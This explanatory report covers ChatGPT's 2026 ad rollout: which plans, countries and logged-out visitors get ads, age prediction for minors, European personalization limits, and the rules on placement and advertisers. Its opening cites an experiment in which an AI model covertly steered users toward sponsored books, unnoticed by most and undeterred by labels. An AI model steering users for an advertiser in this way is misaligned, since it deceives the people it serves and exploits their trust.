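*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. In two experiments, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a large catalog using either an ordinary search engine or an AI model they could talk to. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. With sponsored placement in the search results, about 22% of people picked a sponsored book, barely more than the 20% expected if sponsorship had no effect. When the AI model actively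 promoted the sponsored books in conversation, about 61% did. Most people did not notice that the model was steering them, and adding an explicit "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect.

ChatGPT's standard ad is more like the search placement than the persuasive model. It is a fixed message next to content that, by OpenAI's account, the advertiser did not influence. The comparison is imperfect because a search page shows many options at once, while a ChatGPT user sees one ad under an answer they may already trust. Still, the gap between 22% and 61% suggests that the most important factor is whether the model itself promotes the product, and that a label cannot offset the effect of that promotion.

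This makes Sponsored Agents the most important format to monitor. Users have to click an ad to reach one, so they know more about what they are dealing with than the people in the experiment did, and may be more guarded. But once the chat begins, they are talking to a model that works for the seller, and the label is the main reminder of that.

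## Which plans, sessions and countries get ads

Signed-in users can see ads on the Free and Go plans, but not on Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Edu. Go is a paid plan and has carried ads since the first day of the test, so the common summary "paid plans have no ads" is wrong, as is "only free users see ads".

The mistake is easy to pick up from summaries. The headline of Pogorelec (2026), *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, mentions only free users, although the article names both plans. In *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), OpenAI writes that "ad-free paid plans" are available, which is true but easy to read as covering all paid plans. It also names only Plus, Pro and Enterprise as ad-free. OpenAI's Help Center still listed all five plans as ad-free in late October, so the shorter list is probably an abbreviation, not a sign that Business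 or Edu had lost its exemption.

### Why Go carries ads

OpenAI gave the same reason for putting ads on both plans. In January it said they would help keep ChatGPT "available at free and affordable price points", as quoted in Thurrott's *ChatGPT Go is Now Available Worldwide*. By this reasoning, Go is the affordable option and, like the Free plan, costs more to run than its users pay, much like the cheaper subscriptions that streaming services sell with ads. The argument is plausible, but OpenAI didn't give the cost of running a Go account in its launch post, so outsiders can't tell whether $8 a month would have been enough without ads.

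OpenAI announced the ads on the day it launched Go in the United States, so American subscribers could know about them before signing up. In India, Go had been on sale since August 2025, five months before OpenAI announced any ads, so the first subscribers there had no such notice. Ads reached India about a year after Go did.

Search Engine World's *OpenAI Starts Showing Ads in ChatGPT, a New Frontier for Paid Search* points out the oddity that Free users can opt out of ads but Go subscribers, who pay $8 a month, can't. OpenAI advises Go subscribers who dislike this to go back to Free or upgrade to a plan like Plus.

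The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, since Free users give up messages and tools in return, and higher limits are what Go subscribers pay for. But OpenAI could have offered Go subscribers a similar trade, with limits between those of the two plans, and it gives no reason in the Help Center for not doing so.

### What OpenAI has promised about the other plans

OpenAI has promised that there will always be some way to avoid ads. In January that meant at least one ad-free paid plan. By late October OpenAI had expanded the promise to "ad-free paid tiers and a free no-ads option with additional limits". The article with the October wording also says that the ways of avoiding ads may vary "by region and over time", so the promise doesn't guarantee any particular option in any particular country.

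OpenAI has not promised to keep all of today's ad-free plans ad-free. The Help Center says that these accounts "will not have ads", but not that this is permanent. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reported early in the year that OpenAI had left open the possibility of ads on other paid plans, and Search Engine World described the remaining plans as ad-free "for now".

OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep ads off Plus, because the lack of ads is one reason a Go subscriber might upgrade. Plus was still ad-free on October 21, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026), a Reuters story. But OpenAI has already dropped several launch limits that it stated just as flatly, including the one on logged-out use.

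### Logged-out use

At launch, only people who had signed in could see ads, a rule that TechInformed attributes to OpenAI's own Help Center.

The login rule lasted about ten weeks. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Have Begun Showing Up For Logged-Out Users* first reported the change, which PPC Land dates to the week of April 21–25, 2026. OpenAI did not announce the change. The company declined to speak to AdExchanger and still told users on its site that ads did not appear when they were logged out, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads may now reach logged-out users, expanding available ad inventory*.

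At that point, a trade publication's source contradicted OpenAI's published rule, and the source turned out to be right. In early May, Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported without qualification that US advertisers could reach logged-out users, and OpenAI's current Help Center article refers to "logged-out experiences" that carry ads. Late April is therefore a fairly safe date for the start of ads to logged-out users in the United States. OpenAI's written rule was false for a while, but the company hadn't broken a promise, because a spokesperson had said in February that it would eventually test ads on this group.

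OpenAI probably extended ads to logged-out visitors because it did not have enough conversations to show ads in. According to AdExchanger, some advertisers in the pilot were unhappy that they could not spend as much as they wanted.

The change affects the other eligibility rules because most of them depend on an account. If nobody has signed in, OpenAI has no plan, stated age or ad setting to check. A Plus subscriber who uses ChatGPT without signing in would presumably look like any other visitor and could see an ad. OpenAI compensates for the missing age information by limiting logged-out ads to those "appropriate for all audiences". The setting that removes ads belongs to the Free plan, so a visitor without an account apparently can't use it.

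It is less clear which countries show ads to logged-out users. Digiday cited these ads as an example of how the American market was ahead of the others in May. OpenAI's later description names no countries, so the company may have extended the ads abroad since then.

The rule excluding the Atlas browser from ads at launch probably disappeared because the browser was discontinued. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT Ads* (Zahn, 2026) reported on August 6 that OpenAI would shut Atlas down on August 9, which would explain why the late-October Help Center article no longer mentions it.

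### The country timeline

The plan and login rules apply only where OpenAI has launched ads. The table gives the order in which it did so during 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| February 9 | United States | 1 |
| Probably April | Canada, Australia, New Zealand | 4 |
| June 6 | United Kingdom | 5 |
| June 22 | Japan, South Korea | 7 |
| August 11–17 | Mexico, Brazil | 9 |
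| August 24 | 31 European countries | 40 |
| By September 2 | India and 11 countries in the Middle East and North Africa | 52 |
| September 23 | Indonesia, Malaysia, Philippines, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand, Vietnam | More than 60 |
| By October 1, at least some by September 23 | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, United Arab Emirates | 63 |
| October 21 | 26 more, including 14 in Latin America | 89 |

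Some of these dates are more certain than others. OpenAI announced on March 26 that ads would start "in the coming weeks" in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and Digiday counted all three as live in early May. The June dates come from PPC Land (2026). Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026), published on Friday, August 21, gave the following Monday as the first day in continental Europe.

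OpenAI's statements are inconsistent about when ads launched in Mexico and Brazil. In an August 11 update to its launch post, the company said ads had "now launched" in both countries. PPC Land puts the launch on August 17, when OpenAI announced on LinkedIn that ads were live there. It also cites an early August email to advertisers that described the two launches as coming within a week or so. OpenAI introduces ads gradually in each new country, so some users may have seen them several days before the LinkedIn post. Alternatively, the August 11 update may have been premature.

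OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan* covers the seven Asian markets added on September 23. It gives that day's total as more than 60 countries, so OpenAI must already have launched ads in at least some of Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The two rows that begin with "By" come from stored copies of OpenAI's *Ads Manager Availability*, the list of countries where businesses can buy ads through its self-service tool. The September 2 copy has 52 entries and the October 1 copy has 63.

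That second copy also confirms that 89 countries had ads after the October expansion, the total OpenAI gave. The Information put the total at 83, which is almost certainly a mistake, because it also reported that there were 63 countries in September and that OpenAI was adding 26. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Ads to 31 European Countries* (2026) contains a similar error, giving the total after the European launch as 35 instead of 40. TechRepublic seems to have added the 31 European countries to the first four markets and missed the five that joined over the summer.

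The October group was the most scattered. According to Geo News, it included Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Peru, Nigeria, South Africa, Serbia, Ukraine, Cambodia, Bangladesh and Pakistan. OpenAI had started with places where advertisers already spend heavily. Claire Holubowsky of the research firm Enders Analysis told Digiday in May that the UK, Japan and Brazil had relatively intense online advertising and larger ChatGPT audiences.

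OpenAI's Help Center article refers readers who want to know whether their country currently has ads to the list for advertisers. That list is a reasonable guide, but it shows where a business must be based to buy ads through the self-service tool, so a country missing from it may still have ads. In the UK, users saw ads for 16 days before local businesses could use the tool. In continental Europe, the gap was about a week.

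Ads may not reach every eligible user in a country on the day they launch there. In the United States, OpenAI began with a subset of users and didn't indicate until March that it planned to include everyone on Free and Go, according to EMARKETER. OpenAI doesn't explain in the Help Center whether a user's country is where they live or where they currently are.

### Why Europe started without personalization

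Regions differ most in how much data OpenAI may use to choose an ad. In the United States, OpenAI can use past chats, memory and earlier reactions to ads unless the user turns ad personalization off. In the 31 countries of the August expansion, ads launched without using any of this data. Those countries are Switzerland and the members of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

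Pogorelec explains that a European who asks for help picking a mattress may see an ad based on that topic, their general location and their type of device. OpenAI has to ask permission before using anything more, and people who decline still get ads based on the current topic. Europeans therefore have to opt in to personalization, which Americans get unless they opt out. In late October, OpenAI still described personalized ads as "not initially available" in these European countries. OpenAI's January plan also tied ads to the current conversation, but it mentioned personalization that users could turn off.

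OpenAI's Help Center does not give a legal reason for the difference, but European data protection law is an obvious possible explanation. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies throughout the EEA, a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. That basis can be consent, among others, or the company's "legitimate interests" if the person's own interests and rights don't outweigh them. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about Facebook, that Meta's interest in funding its service with personalized ads did not justify processing users' data for that purpose without their consent.

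ChatGPT's position is, if anything, more delicate than Facebook's. The GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveals things like a person's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, and a company would normally need explicit consent to use such data for advertising. People discuss all of these with ChatGPT, often at length, so a system that searched months of past chats for clues about what someone might buy would almost certainly come across them.

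Besides asking first, OpenAI prepared Europe more carefully than other regions in other ways. On August 15 it emailed European users to say that ads were coming and that it was amending its privacy policy to explain them. PPC Land, which reported the email, noted that there was no comparable public privacy notice when ads started in Mexico and Brazil two days later. Digiday had reported in the spring that OpenAI's conversion pixel, code that tells advertisers what people do after clicking an ad, had gained a consent system of the kind companies use to comply with European privacy rules.

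The GDPR's text can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI treats Switzerland like the rest of the group even though it is outside the EU and the EEA and has its own data protection law. According to PPC Land, a Dublin company, OpenAI Ireland Limited, is legally responsible for the data of users in both the EEA and Switzerland, so OpenAI may find it simpler to run one system for all of them.

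The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but OpenAI doesn't include it in the exception, which implies that personalized ads can run there. The 2023 ruling on Meta came after Brexit, so it doesn't bind British courts. That may have given OpenAI more freedom to personalize ads there, though the company has not said so.

European law still applies to ChatGPT's ads when they aren't personalized. If someone mentions that they need a mattress because of a back injury, the current conversation alone contains information about their health, and OpenAI's system has to process that conversation to pick an ad or decide not to show one. The advantage of the European version is that OpenAI doesn't build a profile of the person over time for advertising. PPC Land names the Irish Data Protection Commission as the lead regulator, and Euronews reported just before the launch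 that it was unclear how regulators would approach ads in chatbots.

### Other regional differences

OpenAI may vary personalization outside Europe as well. On August 31, it wrote that its use of a person's wider ChatGPT activity depends on "the country and a user's settings". The Help Center article lists only the EEA and Switzerland as exceptions, but it could easily be out of date, since OpenAI added 26 countries in a single day.

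Ad settings may also have reached some countries later than the ads themselves. On August 6, according to Notebookcheck, OpenAI's FAQ still limited the settings to Free and Go users in the United States, although ads had been running in the UK for two months. If the FAQ was accurate, British users on the Free plan could not yet choose the Ads-Free option, but it may equally have been out of date. By late October, its wording covered every region where ads were available or would be soon.

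Newer formats such as Sponsored Agents and visual ads also tend to reach Americans first, so at least for a time, users elsewhere saw ads closer to those OpenAI launched in February.

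## How users under 18 are excluded

ChatGPT doesn't show ads to users who have said they are under 18, or who OpenAI predicts are under 18 from signals such as how they use ChatGPT. The rule applies to every plan, so a 16-year-old who pays for Go should see no ads even though an adult on Go does. ChatGPT's terms set a minimum age of 13, so the rule mainly protects 13- to 17-year-olds.

OpenAI's wording of the exclusion has become narrower since February. At launch, OpenAI ruled out ads in any account "where the user tells us or we predict" an age under 18. By October, it ruled out ads in accounts it had identified as those of minors, relying on "account-level age information" and, "where available", on age prediction. The February wording, read in its ordinary sense, covers someone who types "I'm 13" into a chat, but that remark is not obviously account-level information. The words "where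 available" suggest that some accounts with ads may not have age prediction, in which case the rule depends on the age people give when they sign up.

OpenAI has not made the rule permanent. The February promise applied "during our test", and OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, a table comparing the adult and teen versions of ChatGPT, states that "Ads are not currently shown to teens in any tier." The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment from the US children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media, notes that OpenAI makes this promise in help articles, but its privacy and legal documents do not prohibit ads to teenagers. OpenAI could therefore drop the rule without changing its legal terms.

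### How age prediction works

OpenAI described its plan for age prediction in OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction*, before it had announced any ads. The rollout began on January 20, 2026, four days after the ad announcement, with the EU to follow some weeks later. As of late 2026, the process works like this:

1. A new user gives an age. Anyone who enters 13 to 17 goes straight into ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra safeguards that OpenAI introduced in August, and gets no ads.
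2. For other accounts, a model estimates whether the owner is under 18. It can overrule an adult date of birth.
3. If the model predicts a minor, OpenAI moves the account into ChatGPT for Teens and stops showing ads there. A user who previously had the adult version gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.
4. An adult can prove their age through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. OpenAI then removes the teen safeguards and stops running age prediction on that account.

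Age predictions can also change. An account can move into the teen version after months of being treated as an adult's, or leave it if OpenAI decides that the user is 18 or older.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the January rollout post, lists four signals: the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is active, and usage patterns over time. The current Help Center article on ads adds the general topics a person discusses. OpenAI does not publish how much each signal counts. The signals could mislead, since a parent who helps with algebra homework every evening would look a little like a student.

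When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, the January post says, "we default to a safer experience". If that experience is the teen version, it has no ads. OpenAI does not define "confident", however, and a strict reading would put nearly every new adult user in the teen version, because a new account has no history. The default probably applies more narrowly. OpenAI's later and longer explanation, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, does not repeat the statement.

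### Proving an adult's age

An adult in the teen version can open the account settings, select "Verify age" and follow Persona's steps. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate, and says Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days.

In January OpenAI promised that adults wrongly placed in the under-18 version would "always have a fast, simple way" to fix this. By November it had qualified this. Adults can still verify their age at any time if an updated prediction has moved them out of the adult version, but otherwise availability "varies by account". A fault in the mobile apps also showed the option to verify to people who couldn't use it.

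TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults ended up in the teen version during the rollout and were uneasy about giving up privacy to get out. An adult on the Free plan whom OpenAI takes for a teenager sees no ads, and verifying their age would make them eligible for ads again. But it would also give them access to the content and features that OpenAI restricts for teenagers.

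### The two kinds of error

OpenAI acknowledges that "Age prediction is not perfect" but gives no error rate there or in the January post. The one public figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which found that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Keegan in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. The concern inside OpenAI was about a planned mode with erotic content, but the same mistake would also make a minor eligible for ads.

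A minor whom the model mistakes for an adult may see ads, while an adult it mistakes for a minor gets no ads and a more restricted ChatGPT.

Suppose 10% of 1,000,000 accounts on plans with ads belong to minors, and the model catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. These percentages are invented for illustration.

- Of the 100,000 minors, the model catches 90,000 and misses 10,000, who can be shown ads.
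- Of the 900,000 adults, it wrongly flags 45,000 and treats them as minors.

Wrongly flagging 5% of adults produces more mistakes than missing 10% of minors because there are nine times as many adults. A third of the 135,000 flagged accounts belong to adults, so complaints from adults are likely even if the model is fairly good. Only about 1.2% of the accounts that can show ads belong to minors, but they include one in ten of all minors.

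A model like this usually gives each account a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which it treats the user as a minor. Lowering the threshold catches more minors and also flags more adults. Here is the same population with three possible thresholds, again with invented rates:

| Threshold | Minors caught | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors who can be shown ads | Adults treated as minors |
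|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 2% | 20,000 | 18,000 |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 10,000 | 45,000 |
| Low | 95% | 12% | 5,000 | 108,000 |

As the threshold falls, more adults are usually misclassified for each additional minor protected. In this example, moving from the high threshold to the middle one protects 10,000 more minors and misclassifies 27,000 more adults, or about three adults for each minor. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one misclassifies almost 13 adults for each additional minor. Only a better model can reduce both errors at once.

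If the Journal's 12% applied here, 12,000 minors could be shown ads. But it is hard to judge the model from that figure without the error rate for adults, since a company could miss no minors by flagging everyone as under 18. It is also unclear how OpenAI measured the 12%, and the system may have improved since.

OpenAI wrote in its earlier plan that it puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict, which is a reason to set a low threshold for flagging users as under 18. Ad revenue is a reason to set a high one, because adults on Free or Go who are flagged by mistake see no ads. OpenAI could avoid much of this conflict by using a lower threshold for ads alone. Users whose age was in doubt would then see no ads but keep the same version of ChatGPT, and the main cost would be lost revenue. OpenAI's public explanations describe only one classification, which determines both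 whether users can see ads and which version of ChatGPT they get.

### What testers found

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested both ways an account can count as a minor's. Its testers saw no ads on free accounts they had registered with an age of 13. The rule therefore seems to work when teenagers give their real age, at least in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the Institute based all its accounts.

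The testers did often see product recommendations in ChatGPT's answers on those accounts, with photos, prices and links to buy. OpenAI doesn't count these as ads, and the Institute does not report that anyone paid for them. The under-18 rule doesn't cover these recommendations, but a 13-year-old may not notice the difference between them and ads.

Age prediction did much worse. For *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then behaved like young teenagers. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, both during and after school hours. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework, and eventually stated that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies took this into account, and one included "At 13, people can also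 be at wildly different stages of growing". OpenAI still did not move any of the accounts into the teen version or ask the testers to verify their age.

That result is surprising if the model misses only 12% of minors. If misses were random and independent, the chance of all three accounts escaping detection would be about 1 in 600. They probably weren't independent, because the testers followed a similar plan on each account. The model may also need more than a week of activity, and adults imitating teenagers may not reproduce the usage patterns it detects. Even so, a stated age of 13 is about as clear a signal as a user can give. Fowler, who writes as part of the Institute, argues that OpenAI should identify teenagers much faster or check ages more strictly before granting access.

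The Youth AI Safety Institute infers from the eligibility rule that teenagers on adult accounts "can receive ads." Its test does not show that minors saw ads. The Institute doesn't report an ad on any of the 19-year-old accounts, and at least one of them was on a paid plan that has no ads for anyone. The inference is still sound, because a 13-year-old on the Free plan whom OpenAI classifies as an adult meets the same conditions as an actual adult on that plan.

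The change of wording would matter if an ad appeared in the account of a user who had typed that they were 13. The ad would break the February promise on a plain reading of "tells us", but under the October wording, OpenAI could reply that it had not identified the account as a minor's.

The Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, mainly because of how it handled crises and parental alerts. It recommended that OpenAI treat all users as underage until it has verified that they are adults. Applied to ads, this rule would exclude almost all minors, but also every unverified adult. OpenAI reviewed a draft before publication, and the only response the Institute describes in detail is about parental alerts, not age prediction or ads. On the study's summary page, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), the Institute discloses that some of its funding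 comes from makers of technologies it evaluates and says that it keeps full editorial independence.

### Logged-out visitors

Age prediction requires an account, so OpenAI instead limits which ads it shows to logged-out visitors. According to the Help Center, those ads must be suitable for everyone, and only eligible logged-in users can get ads with mature content.

The launch promise still literally holds because it covers only "accounts", and a logged-out visitor isn't using one. In February this made no practical difference because a separate rule kept ads from anyone who had not signed in. Now a 15-year-old with a correctly classified teen account can sign out, ask the same question and see an ad. Most parents who read the February post probably would not have expected that, so OpenAI still complies with the promise's wording but no longer fully achieves its apparent purpose.

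The first known examples were mild. The Keyword, citing AdExchanger, describes a logged-out user who asked about structuring a résumé and saw two ads in 10 to 15 minutes, one for the design service Canva and one for JobCopilot. A teenager looking for a summer job could easily have had the same conversation. The Keyword also notes that OpenAI has no account history in such a session, so it has to choose the ad from the current conversation.

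The all-audiences standard probably excludes few ads, since OpenAI already bars categories like alcohol, gambling and adult content for users of every age. Its Ad policies do not define "mature" ads. The ads the standard most likely excludes are those for R-rated films and M-rated games, which businesses may advertise if the ad and the page it links to are not explicit or graphic. The standard doesn't address the objection that minors should not get ads at all, however harmless the product.

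An undetected minor on an adult account has even less protection than a logged-out minor, because OpenAI may treat them as eligible for mature-content ads. If personalization is on, it may also use their past chats to choose ads.

### Markey's question about teenagers' data

In his January letter, Markey acknowledged the under-18 rule but argued that chatbot ads carry particular risks for young people, who may not recognize an ad inside a conversation. They may also come to see a chatbot as a companion and trust its product recommendations as they would a friend's advice. He asked OpenAI to commit to never using children's and teenagers' data for commercial profiling.

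OpenAI's public response did not address this. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said any advertising would help keep the technology "freely accessible to everyday people" and would follow principles meant to protect trust, according to The Verge Today (2026), which carries a copy of a Verge report.

The under-18 rule covers showing ads, not collecting data that could later help choose them. When the Youth AI Safety Institute created its teen accounts, the settings for memory and personalized ads were on by default. The ad setting has no visible effect while OpenAI shows the user no ads. When users turn 18, their accounts leave the teen version, and OpenAI may then use their past chats and memory to choose ads. Its Help Center article on ads makes no exception for chats they wrote as minors.

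Senator Markey has since proposed a law that would close this gap. According to his office, it would prohibit chatbots from using minors' personal data to profile them, and companies could use what minors type only to answer them or to fix safety problems. The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could enforce it. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports that a new California law will require OpenAI to turn off the ad and marketing settings for teenagers in the state.

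## Which conversations and which advertisers are excluded

An adult on the Free or Go plan can go through a whole chat without seeing an ad, because OpenAI keeps ads out of some conversations and turns some advertisers away. Its placement policy closes certain conversations to every advertiser, so neither an approved dental clinic nor a shoe shop can advertise in a chat about the user's cancer. Under its ad content policy, some advertisers can't appear anywhere in ChatGPT. A vodka brand, for example, can't advertise even under a list of party games.

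People often confuse the rules on which conversations can carry ads with the rules on which advertisers are allowed. After OpenAI relaxed its placement policy on legal advice in April 2026, custom.legal's *ChatGPT ads will not allow law firms for now* explained to lawyers that chats about legal questions could now carry ads, but not ads from law firms.

### The rules in February

In the launch post, OpenAI wrote that ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". This covered topics that are sensitive for the user as well as those where the law restricts what businesses may sell or claim, so on a plain reading it ruled out ads under any health question, even one about which fruits contain vitamin C. OpenAI did not explain whether "near" meant the same answer or the same chat.

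In February, before it published the Ad policies, OpenAI already excluded advertisers in "sensitive or regulated" industries, including dating, health, financial services and politics, according to TechInformed. The launch post added only that OpenAI would be deliberate about which advertisers it admitted and would build protections against scams.

TechInformed cites an Adweek report that early advertisers had to commit at least $200,000, which would also have kept out most small businesses and probably most scammers. Dentsu, an advertising group that took part from the start, said its clients in the test sold things like groceries, packaged goods, software and travel. If OpenAI gave these first partners fuller written rules, it did not publish them until March at the earliest.

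### How the placement policy changed

OpenAI made its main change in April, in version 1.1 of the Ad policies. Medical, legal and financial advice contexts were "no longer categorically blocked from ads by default", though sensitive conversations remained off limits. OpenAI spokesperson Taya Christianson told Marketing Brew, for *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*, that the company was not placing ads widely in such conversations but might do so in limited cases where they made sense. Her examples of non-sensitive contexts were general questions about exercise or diet, and broad financial questions that call for budgeting or educational tools.

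OpenAI also tightened the policy in one respect that spring. Marketing Brew compared the page in June with a copy saved on April 29 and found that OpenAI had added "mental and personal health conversations" to the sensitive contexts. The older copy did not mention personal health. The changelog doesn't record this addition, but it fits with the April change, because once OpenAI stopped blocking medical topics as a group, it needed a rule for the ones it still wanted to block.

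OpenAI's edits to its Help Center article also left more conversations open to ads. By late October, the article barred ads near "sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health, or politics". OpenAI had dropped "regulated" and narrowed "health" to "personal health". TechWyse's *OpenAI Opens ChatGPT Ads to Some Health and Finance Advertisers*, from August, still paraphrases the article as covering "sensitive or regulated topics", so OpenAI may not have dropped "regulated" until the fall.

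Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* warns advertisers not to plan campaigns using the launch post, which still has the February wording. Users who read that post might also wrongly expect no ads under any health question.

### The November 2026 text

According to OpenAI's Ad policies of November 20, the company's safeguards take into account the subject of a conversation, whether that subject is central, and whether someone discloses a sensitive personal situation. A passing reference to a listed subject "does not necessarily make a conversation ineligible". Presenting a conversation as education or fiction isn't enough to make it eligible.

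The policy then lists 19 brand-unsafe contexts and three sensitive user contexts, and notes that the examples are not exhaustive. The brand-unsafe list mainly protects advertisers from appearing beside things like hate speech, sexual content, terrorism or disasters. The sensitive list protects users, and covers:

- emotional dependence on ChatGPT, for example when it displaces human support;
- a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, or serious mental distress in a specific person;
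- personal vulnerability, such as grief, loneliness, coercion, unstable housing, urgent legal trouble or serious financial hardship.

The entry on vulnerability now keeps ads out of many of the conversations that the ban on regulated topics covered in February. For example, someone about to lose their home should not see ads, though someone comparing mortgages may.

OpenAI's brand-unsafe list excludes *requests* to hack, commit fraud or pirate content, so a user who asks how to recognize a phishing email could presumably see an ad for a password manager. The rule for gambling and weapons is broader because it excludes *discussions*, which taken literally would include a question about medieval swords. The alcohol rule covers requests for instructions or promotion, so it probably excludes a request for a cocktail recipe but not a question about the history of Prohibition.

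The November text is clearer than the one it replaced. In *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, Snyder, privacy counsel at the NAI (a self-regulatory body for advertising technology companies), criticized the June version for using loosely defined terms such as "emotionally reliant contexts" and "sensitive user journeys". OpenAI has since replaced both phrases with the fuller descriptions above. Snyder also wanted to know how OpenAI handles borderline cases, but the policy still gives only the general factors.

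OpenAI says eligible advertisers can also use a tool called Negative Phrases to avoid conversations that conflict with their own brand rules. When it announced its visual ads in October, the company said it was "developing new ways to understand brand suitability".

### Five sample conversations

Suppose a user asks which running shoes would suit a first half marathon. Nothing on either list applies, so the chat can include ads. It is less clear whether ads can appear if the user adds that they had a stress fracture in the spring. That is a health condition, but it may be only a passing reference in a question about shoes, and OpenAI doesn't define which conditions count as "sensitive".

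The February wording excluded general questions about vitamins, such as how much vitamin D an adult needs. These questions are probably eligible for ads now, because they don't concern a particular person's condition and closely resemble Christianson's example of a general question about diet. "I'm tired all the time. Could it be vitamin D?" is harder to classify, because the user has described a symptom but has no diagnosis, and the cause could be anything from lack of sleep to a serious illness.

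If a user writes, "I was diagnosed with type 2 diabetes yesterday. What can I eat?", both the Ad policies and the Help Center article suggest that ChatGPT would show no ads, because the diagnosis is the user's own and is central to the question. It is less clear how long the exclusion lasts. OpenAI's rules refer to "conversations", which suggests that ads would stay off if the user then asked for a good kitchen scale in the same chat, but OpenAI does not say so. A new chat about low-sugar recipes the next day would probably be eligible for ads. The placement policy doesn't settle Senator Markey's question of whether the earlier chat could help determine which ad appears.

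The health exclusion covers only the user, relatives and close friends, but the personal vulnerability exclusion includes a serious health condition of any "real person". A chat about a colleague's cancer should therefore be free of ads too.

The ballot measure is the most doubtful of the five. A user who asks for a leaflet urging people to vote for it is asking for political persuasion, which the policy excludes. But a user who just wants to know what the measure would do isn't asking for "advocacy, persuasion, campaigning, or mobilization", the terms OpenAI uses to define political content. On that reading, the chat could carry an ad. The Help Center article excludes "politics" without any such limit, so an ordinary reader would expect no ad. The narrower wording in the Ad policies is probably the better guide, but users are more likely to read the Help Center article. A chat about a measure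 on abortion or immigration would probably carry no ads either way, because OpenAI also bars them from conversations focused on contentious social issues.

Whether ads can appear in a chat about a novel depends on how the violence is written. OpenAI excludes graphic depictions of violence, severe injury, death, torture or gore, and fiction gets no automatic exemption. A user who asks ChatGPT to write a detailed torture scene should see no ads, but one who wants help with the pacing of a detective story, in which the murder happens before the first page, probably can see them. Most requests from novelists fall between these examples. OpenAI doesn't indicate whether one bloody fight in a chat with 40 messages on plot and character would exclude the whole chat, only the answer that contains the fight, or neither.

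### What businesses may advertise

The OpenAI policy of November 2026 sorts advertising into three groups.

| Group | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Accepted | Household and consumer goods, lifestyle products, local services, travel and entertainment, digital products, education |
| Restricted | Healthcare and medicine, financial services, legal services |
| Barred | Dating and adult services, alcohol, tobacco, recreational drugs, gambling, politics, government bodies, counterfeit goods, individual job and housing listings, unsupported wellness claims |

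Many of the bans have exceptions. A casino resort may advertise a hotel stay if gambling isn't the focus, and a hemp company may advertise a cream without THC, the intoxicating compound in cannabis. A job site may advertise itself, but not a particular vacancy.

The ban on government advertising covers public service announcements, so a city health department can't buy ads telling people about flu shots, but a private company that OpenAI has approved could run a flu awareness campaign.

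Every ad must make truthful claims, avoid obscene or discriminatory language, and promote a product that matches the linked page. OpenAI may also remove ads that imitate ChatGPT's appearance or voice closely enough to make users think they are part of the product. This rule supports the visual separation OpenAI promised at launch. It will be harder to apply to Sponsored Agents, because that format is designed for users to chat with the advertiser.

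OpenAI rejects some ads for business reasons. In September it added that it may decline ads that conflict with its "business interests, or competitive position". That month it told AI services that ChatGPT would not carry ads for competitors, according to Sostav's *ChatGPT запретили рекламировать конкурентов* (2026). This exclusion does not protect users, so the lack of ads for rival chatbots is not evidence about their safety or quality.

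### How health, finance and law were let in

OpenAI admitted financial companies first, before it updated its published rules. In May, it confirmed to Sheena that a group of them was taking part in the pilot, and she saw ads from the brokerage Robinhood and the comparison site BestMoney (*OpenAI is allowing financial services brands into the ChatGPT ads pilot*). By mid-June, Marketing Brew had found a new statement in the rules that OpenAI might approve advertisers in finance, healthcare and law case by case. On July 15, according to TechWyse, OpenAI specified which financial and health categories could qualify and in which markets.

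Approved financial advertisers in the United States can now promote most everyday products, including bank accounts, credit cards, mortgages, personal loans, insurance and brokerage services. OpenAI still bars ads for credit repair, debt settlement and debt assistance, as well as alternative investments such as bullion. Customers for the first three are mostly people in financial trouble, so barring those ads complements the placement rule on serious hardship.

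The health list includes dentists, opticians, hospitals, health insurance, medical tests, supplements, consumer medical devices and minor cosmetic procedures, but not prescription drugs. Havas, an advertising group with pharmaceutical clients, told Marketing Brew in June that it had been "pushing" OpenAI to admit them. Drug companies may be able to run some ads under the category for disease awareness campaigns, since they often run such campaigns without naming a product.

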